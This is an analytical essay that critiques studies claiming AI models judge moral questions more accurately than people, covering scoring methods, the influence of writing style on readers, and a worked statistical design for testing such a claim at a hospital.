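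Kozminski's headline is based on *Beyond Human Judgment*, by Maciej Skórski and Alina Landowska. They used more than 250,000 labels that nearly 700 people had given to tweets, Reddit comments and excerpts from news articles. The labels recorded whether a text expressed each of five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They had Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick label the same texts, and used a variant of Dawid and Skene's model to estimate the correct labels and each labeller's error rates.

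The AI models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average they missed 19.4% of the moral content, whereas people missed 52.7%. But they found a moral concern in 16.1% of the texts that didn't express it, compared with 10.1% for people.

The task was to recognise moral language, not to judge right and wrong. One of the researchers' examples of sanctity is "Marriage is sacred and should be protected from secular corruption". An AI that labels this correctly shows that it understands what the writer cares about, but it hasn't judged whether the writer is right. An AI with terrible moral views could label every text perfectly. The paper's results therefore don't justify giving an AI more weight on an ethics panel, even if every number is sound.

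The ranking is also less secure than it looks. The researchers ranked annotators by balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the moral texts that a judge catches and the other texts that it correctly passes over. This gives both kinds of text equal importance, however rare one of them is. The ordinary share of correct labels depends on how common the concern is. If a share s of the texts express it, the average error rates give

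AI models: 0.806s + 0.839(1 − s)

people: 0.473s + 0.899(1 − s)

People label more comments correctly whenever s is below about 15%, and some of the concerns are that rare. The researchers' figures from another paper imply that only about 10% of the Reddit comments express sanctity, even if one annotator's mark is enough to count. If the share in the inferred key is similar, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 90.7% of comments correctly for sanctity and the average person 91.1%. Claude came first on balanced accuracy. Neither score is wrong, but anyone who claims that AI is "more accurate" should say which score they mean, and why misses and false alarms matter as much as that score assumes.

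A top-quarter ranking means less on Reddit than elsewhere, because only six people labelled the comments. When judging whether a text had any moral content at all, the models ranked between the 14th and 57th percentiles for tweets and Reddit comments. They did far better on news, but the researchers call this category unreliable for news because the data don't show which texts people thought had no moral content. GPT-5 mini, which the researchers tested only on news, ranked slightly below the middle on three of the five concerns.

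A harder problem is that the AI's labels helped determine the hidden key used to score it, because the researchers fitted the model separately for each AI, with that AI as an additional annotator. Tweets and Reddit comments had between three and four human labels each on average, which limits the AI's influence. But the 54,867 news excerpts had only 73,001 human labels, so most had one human label alongside the AI's. When the two disagree, the model tends to favour the label from the annotator it estimates to be more reliable. The average contributor had labelled only about 110 excerpts and the AI had labelled all of them, so the AI could shift the key towards its own answers.

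Leaving only the AI out of the key would unfairly favor people, since each person's own labels helped form the key. The tester should leave out whichever judge she is scoring, human or AI, and infer the key from the other judges' labels. When a news excerpt has only one human label, this would leave nothing to score that person against, so such excerpts are of little use for comparing people with AI.

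A different key can turn the result round. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, had already tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the same Reddit comments. There, a comment expressed a concern if any annotator had marked it. These are the shares of each concern that Claude missed:

| Concern | Any annotator's mark is enough | Key inferred by the Dawid–Skene variant |
|---|---|---|
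| Care | 31.6% | 5.3% |
| Fairness | 49.3% | 12.3% |
| Authority | 57.3% | 16.5% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Sanctity | 69.5% | 7.9% |

The earlier paper concluded that language models overlook moral content, while the later one concluded that they notice more of it than people do. The prompts may also have differed, so the answer keys might not explain the whole gap. But Claude's performance on the same comments looks poor by the first key and excellent by the second. The first key counts every careless mark as moral content, which inflates the number of misses. The second tends to discard marks that only one person made, though some of those people may have noticed something real.

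The researchers asked an independent expert to review posts in which the AI had found much more moral content than people had, and the expert sided with the AI on most of them. In one of these posts, somebody asks whether the French president should get rid of "the Algerian dictator", and no human annotator had marked any moral concern. This is reasonable evidence that people miss moral content. A fair check would also include posts in which people had found more than the AI, and would not tell the expert which judgments came from the AI and which from people.

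### Readers' ratings of AI moral advice

Other researchers ask readers which moral answers are better instead of scoring the answers against a key. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 Americans ten pairs of short answers about why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one answer in each pair, and the other was among the best written by 68 students in an introductory philosophy course.

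Readers who didn't know a computer was involved rated GPT-4 higher than the student on seven of ten measures, including intelligence, fairness and trustworthiness. When choosing which answer they agreed with more, they picked GPT-4's about 20 percentage points more often than the student's. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias.

In the one pair of answers that the paper prints in full, GPT-4 and the student both say that the robbery is wrong. Because their verdicts match, a reader who prefers GPT-4's answer must be responding to its explanation or its prose. Preferences can be evidence of accuracy only when the two verdicts differ and readers tend to recognise the right one.

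In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with a more demanding standard, the advice in *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Readers rated GPT-4o's advice slightly higher, including on how correct it was. But rating moral advice as correct is itself a moral judgment, so if ordinary people's moral judgments are too unreliable to settle a question, their ratings of correctness can't settle it either.

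Style could explain much of this. *Scientific Reports* published the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues and later a reply whose title states its conclusion, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025). Aharoni's team had seen this risk and limited the length of GPT-4's answers, but these still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers. The team also accepts that style and content are hard to separate. When they later told readers that a computer had written half the answers, 80% of readers identified the computer's answers more than half the time. About 70% mentioned word choice, and the same share mentioned length.

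In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tried to remove the difference in style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. They used 20 dilemmas from his column that were too recent for the model to have seen. When readers rated a single piece of advice without knowing its source, they rated GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally. When they saw both, they chose GPT-4's as more useful 57% of the time.

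Meincke and colleagues at Wharton also recruited academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. These experts chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the result is compatible with a clear preference for either adviser. It does suggest that the AI's advice wasn't obviously bad to people who know the subject. The researchers acknowledge that their readers judged the advice and its delivery together.

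In a second experiment, with 642 people, readers preferred the AI's advice 46.8% of the time when they knew which advice came from the AI, and 53.7% of the time when the advice was unlabeled. Both groups read the same advice, so the label changed which adviser was preferred more often even though accuracy was the same. A third group, asked before seeing any advice whether they would rather hear from a human expert or an AI, chose the AI only 27.4% of the time. Because this group answered a different question, reading the advice may not fully explain the rise from 27.4% to 46.8%.

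*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which has a co-author at Google DeepMind, looked at both style and suspicion of AI. The researchers collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two GPT-3.5 models. Another 230 people guessed whether a person or an AI had written each answer and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one. They agreed more with people's answers on everyday, nonmoral questions, but more with the AI's on dilemmas that involve harming someone personally, such as pushing a man off a bridge to save five others.

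Readers agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, regardless of the real source. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as prejudice against AI, but readers formed their own beliefs about the source, so some may have disagreed with an answer first and then decided that a machine wrote it. The Wharton experiment is better evidence of prejudice because the researchers decided at random who saw the labels.

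Garcia's team also shortened the older model's answers and added typing errors, and readers then showed no preference for the AI on the personal dilemmas. This is weak support for the stylistic explanation, because readers' preference for this model's original answers hadn't been statistically clear either. Only the newer model had a clear advantage, and the team didn't restyle its answers. Length and typing errors didn't predict agreement on their own. The newer model also endorsed harmful acts in these dilemmas less often than people did, so readers may have liked its verdicts rather than its style. The models are several generations old, and today's may differ in style and judgment.

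A better experiment would separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the verdict. The tester would choose a case on which the AI and the committee disagree, have each of them argue for both verdicts, and show readers all four arguments without saying who wrote them. If readers prefer the AI's arguments for both verdicts, they are responding to its writing. This is a serious possibility, given how persuasive AI now is in contests. If readers prefer one verdict regardless of who argues for it, the tester has learned which verdict people find convincing, and can then test whether they still do after discussion.

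### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An AI could match the target on every test question without responding to anything that matters morally. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it produces morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it bases those answers on morally relevant considerations. A model that has learned to imitate good moral reasoning may perform well without being competent.

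Moral accuracy measures how often someone's judgments are right, whatever their reasons. A nurse who condemns a doctor's lie only because she dislikes the doctor is still right if the lie was wrong. An AI could likewise be more accurate than people without having the right reasons, so a claim that it understands morality needs separate evidence.

But reasons affect how far a test result will carry over to new cases. Suppose an AI relies on familiar wording. It is right on 95% of ordinary cases but only 10% of cases in which the usual wording is misleading, such as a "lie" that both people know is a joke. A nurse who attends to the relevant facts is right on 90% of both kinds:

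| Cases | Share with misleading wording | AI | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test | 2% | 93.3% | 90% |
| The hospital's own | 20% | 78% | 90% |

The AI ranks first on the test, and its 93.3% is high enough for it to overrule all three people on the panel from the first section. But on the hospital's own cases, it is the weaker judge by 12 points.

The tester can find this out by reporting accuracy separately on pairs of cases, like those suggested for the reference panel, in which a small edit should change the verdict. She doesn't have to settle whether the AI really understands anything. Reading the AI's explanations is a weaker check, because an explanation can contradict the verdict, as Elkins and Chun found, or sound right but have had little influence on it.

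### Turning a vague claim into one that could fail

Suppose a company tells a hospital that its AI has a better conscience than people do. The hospital could ask the company to agree to this instead:

| The claim must specify | The hospital's version |
|---|---|
| Which AI | One version of one model, with fixed instructions and the options in random order |
| Which people | The ethics committee, by majority vote, before it sees the AI's verdict |
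| Which questions | A random 400 of the committee's past cases, with the full files |
| Which target | What the town's residents would conclude after informed discussion |
| Which method | 40 groups of 15 residents each discuss ten cases without any AI, then vote in private |
| Shared errors | The AI repeats no more of the groups' mistakes than the committee does |
| Margin | The AI matches the target more often than the committee by at least 5 percentage points |
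| Refuting result | The whole 95% interval for the AI's lead lies below 5 points |

Since these are past cases, the committee members who vote should not be the ones who originally decided them. The hospital should also check that none of the cases were published where the model might have learned the outcome.

Say the AI matches the residents on 328 cases (82%) and the committee matches them on 300 (75%). The lead is 7 points. How certain it is depends on the cases where only one of them matched. If the AI alone matched on b = 60 cases and the committee alone on c = 32, out of n = 400, the standard error of the lead is

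√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(92 − 1.96) / 400 = 2.4 points

and the 95% interval runs from 2.4 to 11.6 points. (In practice it would be somewhat wider, because each group of residents decides ten cases.) The AI did better than the committee, but the interval includes leads on both sides of 5 points, so the hospital has neither confirmed the claim nor refuted it. If the lead stayed at 7 points, it would take about 2,200 cases to push the whole interval above 5.

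The hospital must not now lower the margin to 2 points and claim success. If it only wanted to know whether the AI was better by any amount, it could have chosen a margin of zero at the start, and 400 cases would have been enough.

The company would have had to withdraw the claim if the AI alone had matched on 46 cases and the committee alone on 50. The AI would then have been 1 point behind, with an interval from 5.8 points behind to 3.8 ahead, making a lead of 5 points implausible.

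The assumption about shared errors should be checked separately. A group of 15 residents will sometimes reach a verdict that the town as a whole wouldn't. If these mistakes are unrelated to the AI or the committee, they shrink the measured lead. With a key that is right 90% of the time, a true lead of 7 points would show up as 5.6 on average. Mistakes that the AI repeats and the committee avoids inflate the AI's lead by two cases each, because the AI gets a match that should have gone to the committee. If the AI repeated 14 more of the groups' mistakes than the committee did, correcting them would erase its lead of 28 cases.

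That could happen if the people who wrote the residents' briefing papers used an AI or relied on articles that the model had learned from. The hospital could have a second team write new briefing papers for 100 of the cases, give them to new groups, and see whether the AI's lead stays about the same. With so few cases, the hospital would notice only a large drop, and the test wouldn't reveal a blind spot that the whole town shares with the AI. It doesn't have to for this target, which includes any view the town would keep after discussion.

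If the lead holds up, the hospital can publish its numbers under a more modest and accurate headline than the company's: "AI matched residents' considered verdicts more often than our ethics committee did".
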